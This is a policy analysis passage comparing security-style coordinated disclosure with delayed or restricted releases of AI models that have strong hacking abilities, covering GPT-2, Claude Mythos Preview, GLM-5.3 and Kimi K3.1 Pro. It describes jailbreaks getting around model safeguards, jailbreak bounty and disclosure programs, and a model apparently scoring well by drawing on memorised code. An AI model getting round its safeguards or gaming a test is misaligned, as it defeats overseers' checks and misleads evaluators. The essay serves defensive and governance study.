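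Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) listed the concentration of power among the risks of caution. They suggested that an established process for deciding on releases would reduce this risk, because laboratories could no longer cite misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. A delay of a few months also concentrates power much less than permanent secrecy does.

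In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had got out that April. Within weeks, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had become known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He expected an expensive overhaul of software and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it.

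Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal who can steal files through a web browser flaw still has to get people to visit a malicious page. These few weeks don't give either side much evidence, because serious harm could take longer to appear and a rise in disclosures partly reflects defenders finding and fixing flaws.

### A head start instead of permanent secrecy

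Developers have options besides releasing a dangerous capability or suppressing it forever, though both sides often argue as if they didn't. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner assumes that the capability will spread and asks what people should do before it does. She was answering a proposal to keep models that terrorists could misuse out of their reach indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and adding technical safeguards.

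She objects that the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, even though the best models cost more to train than their predecessors. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously costly even with a physical bottleneck to control.

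Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the leading ones an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Against hacking, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, and building new capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for key materials, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had earlier argued more generally, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread will do.

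An adaptation buffer works much like an embargo, since a few organizations have something dangerous while others prepare for its release. But nobody sets the date when the buffer ends, because it ends when other developers catch up, and nobody can grant an extension to a defender who needs more time. Toner thinks developers can still lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of the most advanced models for a while, as most already do, and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. They could make such forecasts with, for example, trials of how much a model helps people with hazardous biological work.

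The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones has been getting shorter. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were about 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By June 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at about four months, according to aicentral's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. That is close to the 120 days that Project Zero used to allow for writing and installing a patch. It is long enough to fix many flaws in well-maintained software, but not to replace a hospital's old equipment or develop a new vaccine. These estimates are of general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower.

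Toner doesn't claim that buffers will always be long enough. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare, or several threats could arrive at once. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience with that kind of problem.

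### Repairing DNA screening before publication

One biological project followed the security model closely. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that open-source AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that this software did not reliably recognize them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, helped repair the software before publishing the study in *Science*.

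The team began in late 2023 and modeled its approach on how security researchers handle zero-days, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. For ten months it worked confidentially with outside partners on ways to test and correct the screening tools. DNA suppliers worldwide had adopted the patches by the time the study appeared in October 2025. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. The practical danger from the remaining 3% is unknown because the team had only computer predictions of what the proteins would do. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a later study by the same group, tested four patched tools in another way. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

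This worked because the flaw was in screening software, which a few identifiable vendors could patch. The AI design tools were already public and nobody withdrew them, so the case is only indirect evidence for delaying a model. But it does show that defenders can sometimes reduce the danger from a model they can't recall by fixing a step that attackers depend on.

The researchers were more secretive than coordinated disclosure normally requires. They sorted their data and code by hazard and passed them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. To get access, applicants tell its reviewers who they are and how they will use the material, and those approved sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The restrictions have no fixed end date, but the nonprofit can lift them if the risk subsides. The government and biosecurity experts whom the team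 consulted had disagreed about restricting access, and some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work.

DNA synthesis screening protects people only where suppliers do it properly. The industry wrote its first voluntary standards in 2009, and most screening remains voluntary and uneven, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). A bill introduced by two US senators in 2026 would make screening mandatory. Better AI could weaken even universal screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may keep the means of starting a pandemic from most people for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. Current tools look mainly for proteins already known to be dangerous, and one outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which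 new proteins could be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

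## What happened when AI developers delayed or restricted releases?

The researchers who repaired DNA screening software had to work around AI tools that anyone could already download. A developer that still controls its model can act earlier, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot each delayed, restricted or weakened a model that could help people attack software.

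### GPT-2 (2019)

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text in fluent English. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and published a version less than a tenth that size. Although OpenAI called this responsible disclosure, it had no vendor to warn and set no date for publishing the rest.

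At first no outsider had the full model. In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and began arranging to share the larger ones with selected research groups, including teams at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. It published a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model on November 5. The delay lasted 264 days, almost three times the 90 days that Project Zero gave vendors.

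The research groups measured the danger but found no way to remove it. When the Cornell team asked people how credible they found the generated text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version 6.72, so the last step in the release added little credibility. The Middlebury team showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. After nine months, nobody had anything like a software patch, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would predict for a model that imitates human writing.

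The delay had also lost most of its purpose by August 22, when the Brown students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own model of the same size. They had adapted the Grover team's public code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI held its version back for another 75 days, then reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published. Since anyone could have downloaded the students' model during that time, the hazard was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared, although a competent propagandist would have left little evidence.

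### Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company said the model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them largely by itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's main comparison with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also described engineers with no security training who asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

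About 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access first through Project Glasswing. They were supposed to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

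Developers fixed some flaws before the announcement. Willison traced one fix to OpenBSD, whose developers had patched a flaw in 27-year-old code on March 25. Any attacker who knew about the flaw could have crashed an OpenBSD server by sending it a few pieces of data.

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It also reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical.

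Open-source projects got much less repaired. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 of them, with these results by the same date:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The stages overlap a little because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic explained the low rate by saying that many reports were recent and that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

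Companies patched flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies could decide what to fix and had paid staff to do it, while most open-source maintainers had to fit the work around other commitments. A model that was better at finding flaws did not give those maintainers more time to fix them.

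Maintainers of open-source software were still not catching up with reported flaws in the autumn. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The share fixed was therefore about 4%. This isn't directly comparable with the 14% from May, which covered only serious flaws, and neither figure includes what partners fixed in their own products.

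It is also uncertain how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners needed Mythos Preview to find. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model was a big jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in discovering them was much less clear. Anthropic itself wrote that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Mozilla's results suggest a real gain, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Many of the flaws Glasswing found may therefore have come from persuading 50 large organizations to search at the same time, with free credits, rather than from withholding the model from everyone else. The restriction did more to keep attackers from turning flaws into working attacks.

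Anthropic partly ended the restriction after 63 days. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Anthropic says that governments and private testers had by then spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, so it may have been waiting for their results when it made the earlier statement. Still, outsiders had no published standard for judging when the safeguards became good enough.

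Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. By its account, the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The government's letter gave no details, so only Anthropic's side is public. The suspension was temporary, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations. By the end of the summer, attackers could download a comparable model, which no such order could have switched off.

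### GLM-5.3 (August 2026)

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practice security tasks, so only the speed of the improvement could have surprised the company.

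Z.ai's own tests compare the model with its predecessor and with Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploit tasks completed in six hours) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The first result may overstate the model's ability to find flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Remembering the original code makes changes easier to notice, but it doesn't help with code the model has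 never seen. Irregular had observed the same behavior in closed models.

Z.ai gave its security partners the model first, but little is public about what they did with it in those two weeks. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried it for finding bugs and expected its low cost to help defenders, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but that total includes flaws found by earlier GLM models.

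The two-week delay could not have given many vendors time for repairs, since Anthropic's average for patching one serious flaw is about two weeks. Z.ai mostly presented the delay as time to improve its safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three: a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to make the model refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training would have been included in the weights, which Z.ai published on schedule.

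That training did not work well. Irregular gave the published model 13 realistic attack scenarios, and the model refused none. It completed three at least once, which Irregular said was the best result it had seen from an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

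Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in both halves of that comparison. They also reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the two models performed about equally on this test. This result also suited Anthropic's argument that dangerous abilities were spreading. The researchers acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from GLM-5.3.

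Organizations that don't sell models agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Fasano and colleagues note that on September 17 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These findings support Z.ai's claims about the model's ability but don't show whether two weeks was long enough.

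Some defenders have reason to want a model with weak safeguards, because screening that stops an attacker from asking about an exploit can also stop a victim who is trying to understand one. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in that summer, restrictions on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, Axios reported. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026)

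Moonshot tried to reduce the hazard rather than delay it by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that filtering lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81% on an internal test that Moonshot has not published. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model gained 48 points instead of 57.5. The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement.

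We would expect this if a model's hacking ability comes largely from its programming skill. Z.ai's unexpected gains fit this explanation, since the company was also training GLM-5.3 to write better code. A developer could filter out every description of an attack and still produce a model that understands code well enough to find its flaws. Lowering the score much further might have required Moonshot to make the model worse at the ordinary programming that customers want.

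According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, 12 days after the first release. Until then, people could use the model only through services that kept the weights private. Filtering training data doesn't depend on such a delay and is harder to undo than Z.ai's safeguards, though 81% still leaves much that an attacker can use. Filtering also deprives defenders of material that would have helped them test their own systems.

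Nobody outside the company can judge how much weaker the model is. A drop of 9.5 points on a secret test could mean it fails at the most dangerous tasks, or only that it makes a few more mistakes on easy ones. The filtering is harder to evaluate than Z.ai's delay, which at least had dates anyone could check.

### How long was the head start?

Defenders have a head start while they can use a capability and attackers can't get an equivalent. If GLM-5.3 is the equivalent of Mythos Preview, Glasswing gave defenders a head start of 143 days, from April 7 to August 28, when Z.ai's two-week delay ended and the weights became public. That is 53 days longer than a 90-day embargo and over three times as long as CERT/CC's 45 days.

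But most defenders started later than April 7.

| Defender | Start | Days before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April 7 | 143 |
| Maintainer who received a report on May 22 | May 22 | 98 |
| Organizations added to Glasswing | June 2 | 87 |
| Z.ai's security partners | August 14 | 14 |

The hospitals and power companies that joined in June had less than 90 days, and they often run equipment that is slow to update. Maintainers could start work only when they received a report. On May 22 Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed serious flaws, so the maintainers responsible for them had less than 98 days. A few defenders had longer than the table shows, since Anthropic was already reporting flaws in March.

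Anthropic then used a 90-day disclosure deadline, though it did not enforce it strictly. Under that deadline, all 530 serious flaws reported by May 22 should have been patched or made public by August 20, eight days before the weights came out. More than two months after GLM-5.3's release, VulnCheck counted very few fixes. The head start was long enough by disclosure standards, but volunteers could not use most of it.

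GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on Fasano and colleagues' exploit test. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, used an index that combines several security tests and found GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If open-weight models stayed that far behind, they would catch up with Mythos Preview in October or November. The 143 days are therefore closer to a minimum than a settled figure.

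The difference matters less to a maintainer with an unpatched flaw than it might seem, because an attacker only needs a model that can exploit that flaw, even if it trails Mythos Preview on some tests. Even GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published on June 16, had about the same hacking ability as Opus 4.6, then only four months old, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Opus 4.6 was poor at writing exploits for Firefox, but many programs are easier to attack than a modern browser.

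Defenders kept part of their advantage after August 28. By then, vetted organizations had Mythos 5, which did much better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, and they could use it to test their patches. Attackers had caught up only with the model that defenders were using in April. Defenders who stay in such a program keep an advantage as long as closed models stay ahead, but those who were never admitted benefit only through the patches that members write.

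Anthropic had expected a longer interval. On June 2, it predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 87 days later. The prediction did not strictly fail, because it was about many companies, but attackers need only one such model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had already found that the gap was closing, with recent open-weight models matching closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

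Some people doubted that restricting one company's model could achieve much. Ten days after GLM-5.2 came out, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cited a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He took it to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking tools away from attackers. Uren was right that the restriction could not last, but a temporary one still helps anyone who fixes their software before it ends. Mozilla, for example, had patched its 271 flaws by May.

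### A norm, self-interest or government pressure?

Government pressure is the weakest explanation for these decisions. No government is known to have asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-2 or Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The June order against Fable 5 forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already chosen to release. Anthropic objected, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set by law. By August, the US government was reviewing the most advanced models as part of their release, which may have contributed to later restrictions by American companies. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese companies, but the US government was considering rules for open-weight models when they made their decisions, so either might have wanted to look careful. There is no public evidence that this motivated them or that the Chinese government asked them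 to hold back.

Self-interest explains more of these decisions. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", although he thought Anthropic's caution was justified in this case. Glasswing also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software companies, which might later pay for it. Z.ai's two-week delay did the company little harm and led to news coverage comparing GLM-5.3 with the best American models. These benefits don't prove that the stated concerns were insincere. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales and offered $100 million in credits, which is a large expense if it only wanted publicity.

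The length of each restriction also roughly matches how the developer earns its money and reputation. Anthropic can charge vetted customers for a restricted model indefinitely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires organizations to register before they can use its most capable models for security exploits, and contrasts this with Z.ai's temporary measures. A developer known for open weights benefits only once it publishes them, and Z.ai and Moonshot did so within two weeks. If all these companies were following the same norm, their waiting times should depend more on the hazard and less on their business. GPT-2 is the exception, since OpenAI meant to publish the weights and still waited nearly nine months. But in 2019 OpenAI had no product to sell and no close competitor, so it had little to lose by waiting.

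There are some signs of a norm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai all gave a chosen group access before the public and cited the harm the model might do as the reason for the delay. In August, a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said Z.ai was the first Chinese developer they knew of to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai could have published the weights two weeks sooner, on August 14, without breaking any known rule. It seems to have thought that other people expected some precaution, which is one of Bicchieri's two conditions for a norm. There is less evidence for her other condition, that people believe others will follow the rule too. In May, Anthropic warned that a competitor might release a similar model without adequate safeguards.

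The companies also disagree about what a careful release involves. Anthropic's main complaint about GLM-5.3 was that Z.ai had published it without meaningful safeguards. On that view, waiting another two weeks or two months would have made little difference unless Z.ai had found safeguards that people could not remove from the weights. Z.ai argued that defenders everywhere needed the model, and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". By that reasoning, keeping Mythos 5 for approved organizations leaves most defenders without help. AI developers have not yet agreed on what their delays are for, whereas security researchers in 2000 agreed that a delay was for writing a patch, even as they argued about whether a vendor should get 14 days or 45.

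## What would a disclosure-style norm for model releases have to contain?

The researcher who found the flaw in the law firms' upload program knew that a working exploit was reason enough to report it. She knew whom to tell and how long to wait, and CERT/CC could step in if the vendor ignored her. She could expect credit for waiting and criticism from her peers if she published recklessly. A norm for releasing AI models would need a counterpart for each of these: a test for when it applies, someone to notify, a set waiting period, a neutral coordinator, a reward for complying and a penalty for defying it. Several existing proposals have some of these parts, but most deal with reports about a model and leave the decision to release it with the developer.

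### Proposals for reporting dangers and flaws

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI abilities that could endanger the public. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies and research groups. Under their plan, whoever discovers such an ability, whether the developer, a hired tester or an independent researcher, reports it to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator judges how serious it is and alerts defenders, such as other AI companies, firms that make DNA to order or agencies that protect infrastructure.

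O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented case in which a company discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them patched, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. The case includes no release date and no decision about whether the company may release the model. O'Brien and colleagues list pausing deployment among many possible responses, and they warn that publishing weights too early could leave defenders too little time to prepare. But a company that reported promptly and published the weights the next day would still have met its duty to report.

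Two other proposals concern flaws in AI systems. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, from Cattell and colleagues, combines fuller public documentation of each model with automatic checking of reports and an independent panel to settle disputes. FLARE-AI, built by Longpre and colleagues, is an online form with six required answers. It can send one report to every developer, coordinator and incident database the reporter selects. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies warn each other about significant risks and share ways to reduce them.

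The most complete proposal covers jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round and grade them by a published standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once, under a limited embargo. Afterward, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty from a fund the companies pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took to fix its models, which would make slow companies look bad.

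This has all six parts of the security norm, but it works only if the developer can repair the model. The developer can do that for a model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, old copies would still be in use and vulnerable to the same jailbreak when the embargo ended.

### What AI bounties pay for

Existing bounties for AI flaws resemble the more restrictive bug bounties for software. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The companies choose who may take part, require a non-disclosure agreement and grade reports by standards participants can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Participants may also be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

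Anthropic's program for hacking jailbreaks has more open terms than its weapons program. The company opened it after the US government cut off access to Fable 5, and anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may tell other companies and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but they don't get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to outside pressure, since the weapons program covers risks at least as severe.

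Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both authors test models for a living or have reported jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms, but the companies' rules state the exclusions.

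None of these bounties pays a developer to delay a model. They reward outsiders for finding ways around safeguards, usually after release.

| Proposal | Subject of the report | Who receives it | Role in release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use disclosure (O'Brien and colleagues) | Dangerous abilities | Government coordinator, then defenders | A pause is one possible response |
| Flaw disclosure (Cattell and colleagues) | Flaws in AI systems | Developer, with a panel for disputes | None |
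| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | Flaws, hazards and incidents | Whomever the reporter selects | None |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | Ways around safeguards | Affected companies and governments | None |

Fewer proposals address release directly. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiers of openness, in which developers share more of a model as they demonstrate that doing so is safe. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights in high-stakes fields might be available only to verified users, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, sets out a range of approaches to managing access to hacking abilities. The strictest, "Deny by Default", limits the riskier abilities to selected defenders. These proposals specify who should have access under given conditions,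 but they do not give defenders a date to work toward.

### Turning a report into a release date

A finder can show that a software flaw is real by exploiting it, but a model's dangerous ability is a matter of degree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written their own thresholds beyond which a model needs more safeguards or must stay private. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, object that these thresholds determine whether to deploy a model but not how to release one that passes but is still dangerous. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed found the current definitions too vague, and some said that a test designed for one company's model could be hard to run on another's.

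A shared trigger for delaying release over hacking risk might be that a model builds working exploits for current versions of widely used software, and does so much more often than any model people can already download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere, which is why the comparison with downloadable models matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* raises the worry that evaluations are better at detecting danger than at showing that a model is safe. This is less of a problem for starting a delay than for ending one, because a single alarming result can justify a delay, while a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something.

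Nobody has a well-supported figure for how long defenders' head start should be. Landolt and colleagues modeled a laboratory that gives defenders a new model some weeks before attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from the patch. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. For the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start in their analysis was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. These figures are uncertain because the estimates of how fast each side works came from a language model playing five security experts.

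Commey built a different model, in which the best delay was 1.72 years, but he warns against treating that figure as a recommendation. He assumed that capable attackers would need about a year to find a substitute, far longer than the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. He would rather tie release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. Milestones track whether defenders are ready, which is the purpose of the delay, but when CERT/CC waited for patches, vendors could stall. A developer that sells restricted access might also welcome a missed milestone. A fixed final date, with earlier release if defenders finish sooner, would prevent open-ended delay, though some defenders would not be ready in time.

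The developer also needs somebody to notify, because it can't contact every software vendor. A US government coordinator could reach American vendors and infrastructure operators, but a Chinese company might hesitate to show a US agency its new hacking model before release. American companies would have the same concern about China's ministry, which shares reports of flaws with a body that has ties to an intelligence service. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to verify flaws found with AI and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. Gold Eagle could distribute what a withheld model finds, but Commey notes that the announcement included no results for repairs. A developer would still need someone to confirm the danger and agree on a date.

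The reward for complying and the penalty for not complying are the least developed parts of the norm. An open-weight developer gains little by waiting, so a coordinator could offer it free expert testing, and governments could favor compliant developers when buying AI services. The penalty would be mostly criticism, as in security. Fasano and colleagues worked for a competitor of Z.ai when they criticized its safeguards, so a neutral body that published each developer's test results and release dates would be more credible.

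### A worked example: 120 days

Suppose a company of 80 people is known for its open-weight models. On day 0, its testers find that an unreleased model can build working exploits for current versions of popular software, and that no downloadable model does this nearly as well. The company, dates and rates in this example are invented.

By day 3 the company has told the coordinator, which runs its own secret tests on the company's servers and confirms the result on day 10. The company then announces that it will publish the weights on day 120. A security researcher would normally keep quiet during an embargo, but O'Brien and colleagues reason that defenders have time if attackers either don't know about an ability or can't get it. The company can be open because attackers can't get the ability while the weights are private. The announcement earns the company some credit and lets anyone check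 the date, though rivals also learn from it what is possible.

From day 10, the coordinator's chosen vendors use the model over the internet, so they can't leak the weights. The small vendor of the law firms' upload program isn't among them, but the AI company also scans software for others. Z.ai did this with OpenVuln, a service it launched alongside GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. On day 20 the model finds the file-name flaw, and the coordinator sends the vendor a report with a draft patch. The vendor releases a tested patch on day 45, and by day 100 most of the 4,000 firms have installed it. After the coordinator has warned users of any products that still lack a patch, the company publishes the weights on day 120.

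The chance that a given defender finishes in time depends on how soon attackers could get an equivalent model elsewhere. Commey gives the formula

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay. If a vendor needs 60 days on average, μ is 1/60 per day.

| Defender's average time | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Protected first, 120-day delay | Protected first, 240-day delay |
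|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (a quick vendor) | 240 days | 73% | 79% |
| 240 days (a hospital) | 240 days | 32% | 43% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 49% | 50% |
| 240 days | 60 days | 18% | 20% |

When a substitute is likely within two months, doubling the delay protects almost nobody else. Helping the hospital work faster does far more. If it could work as fast as the quick vendor, its chance of being protected under a 120-day delay would rise from 18% to 49%.

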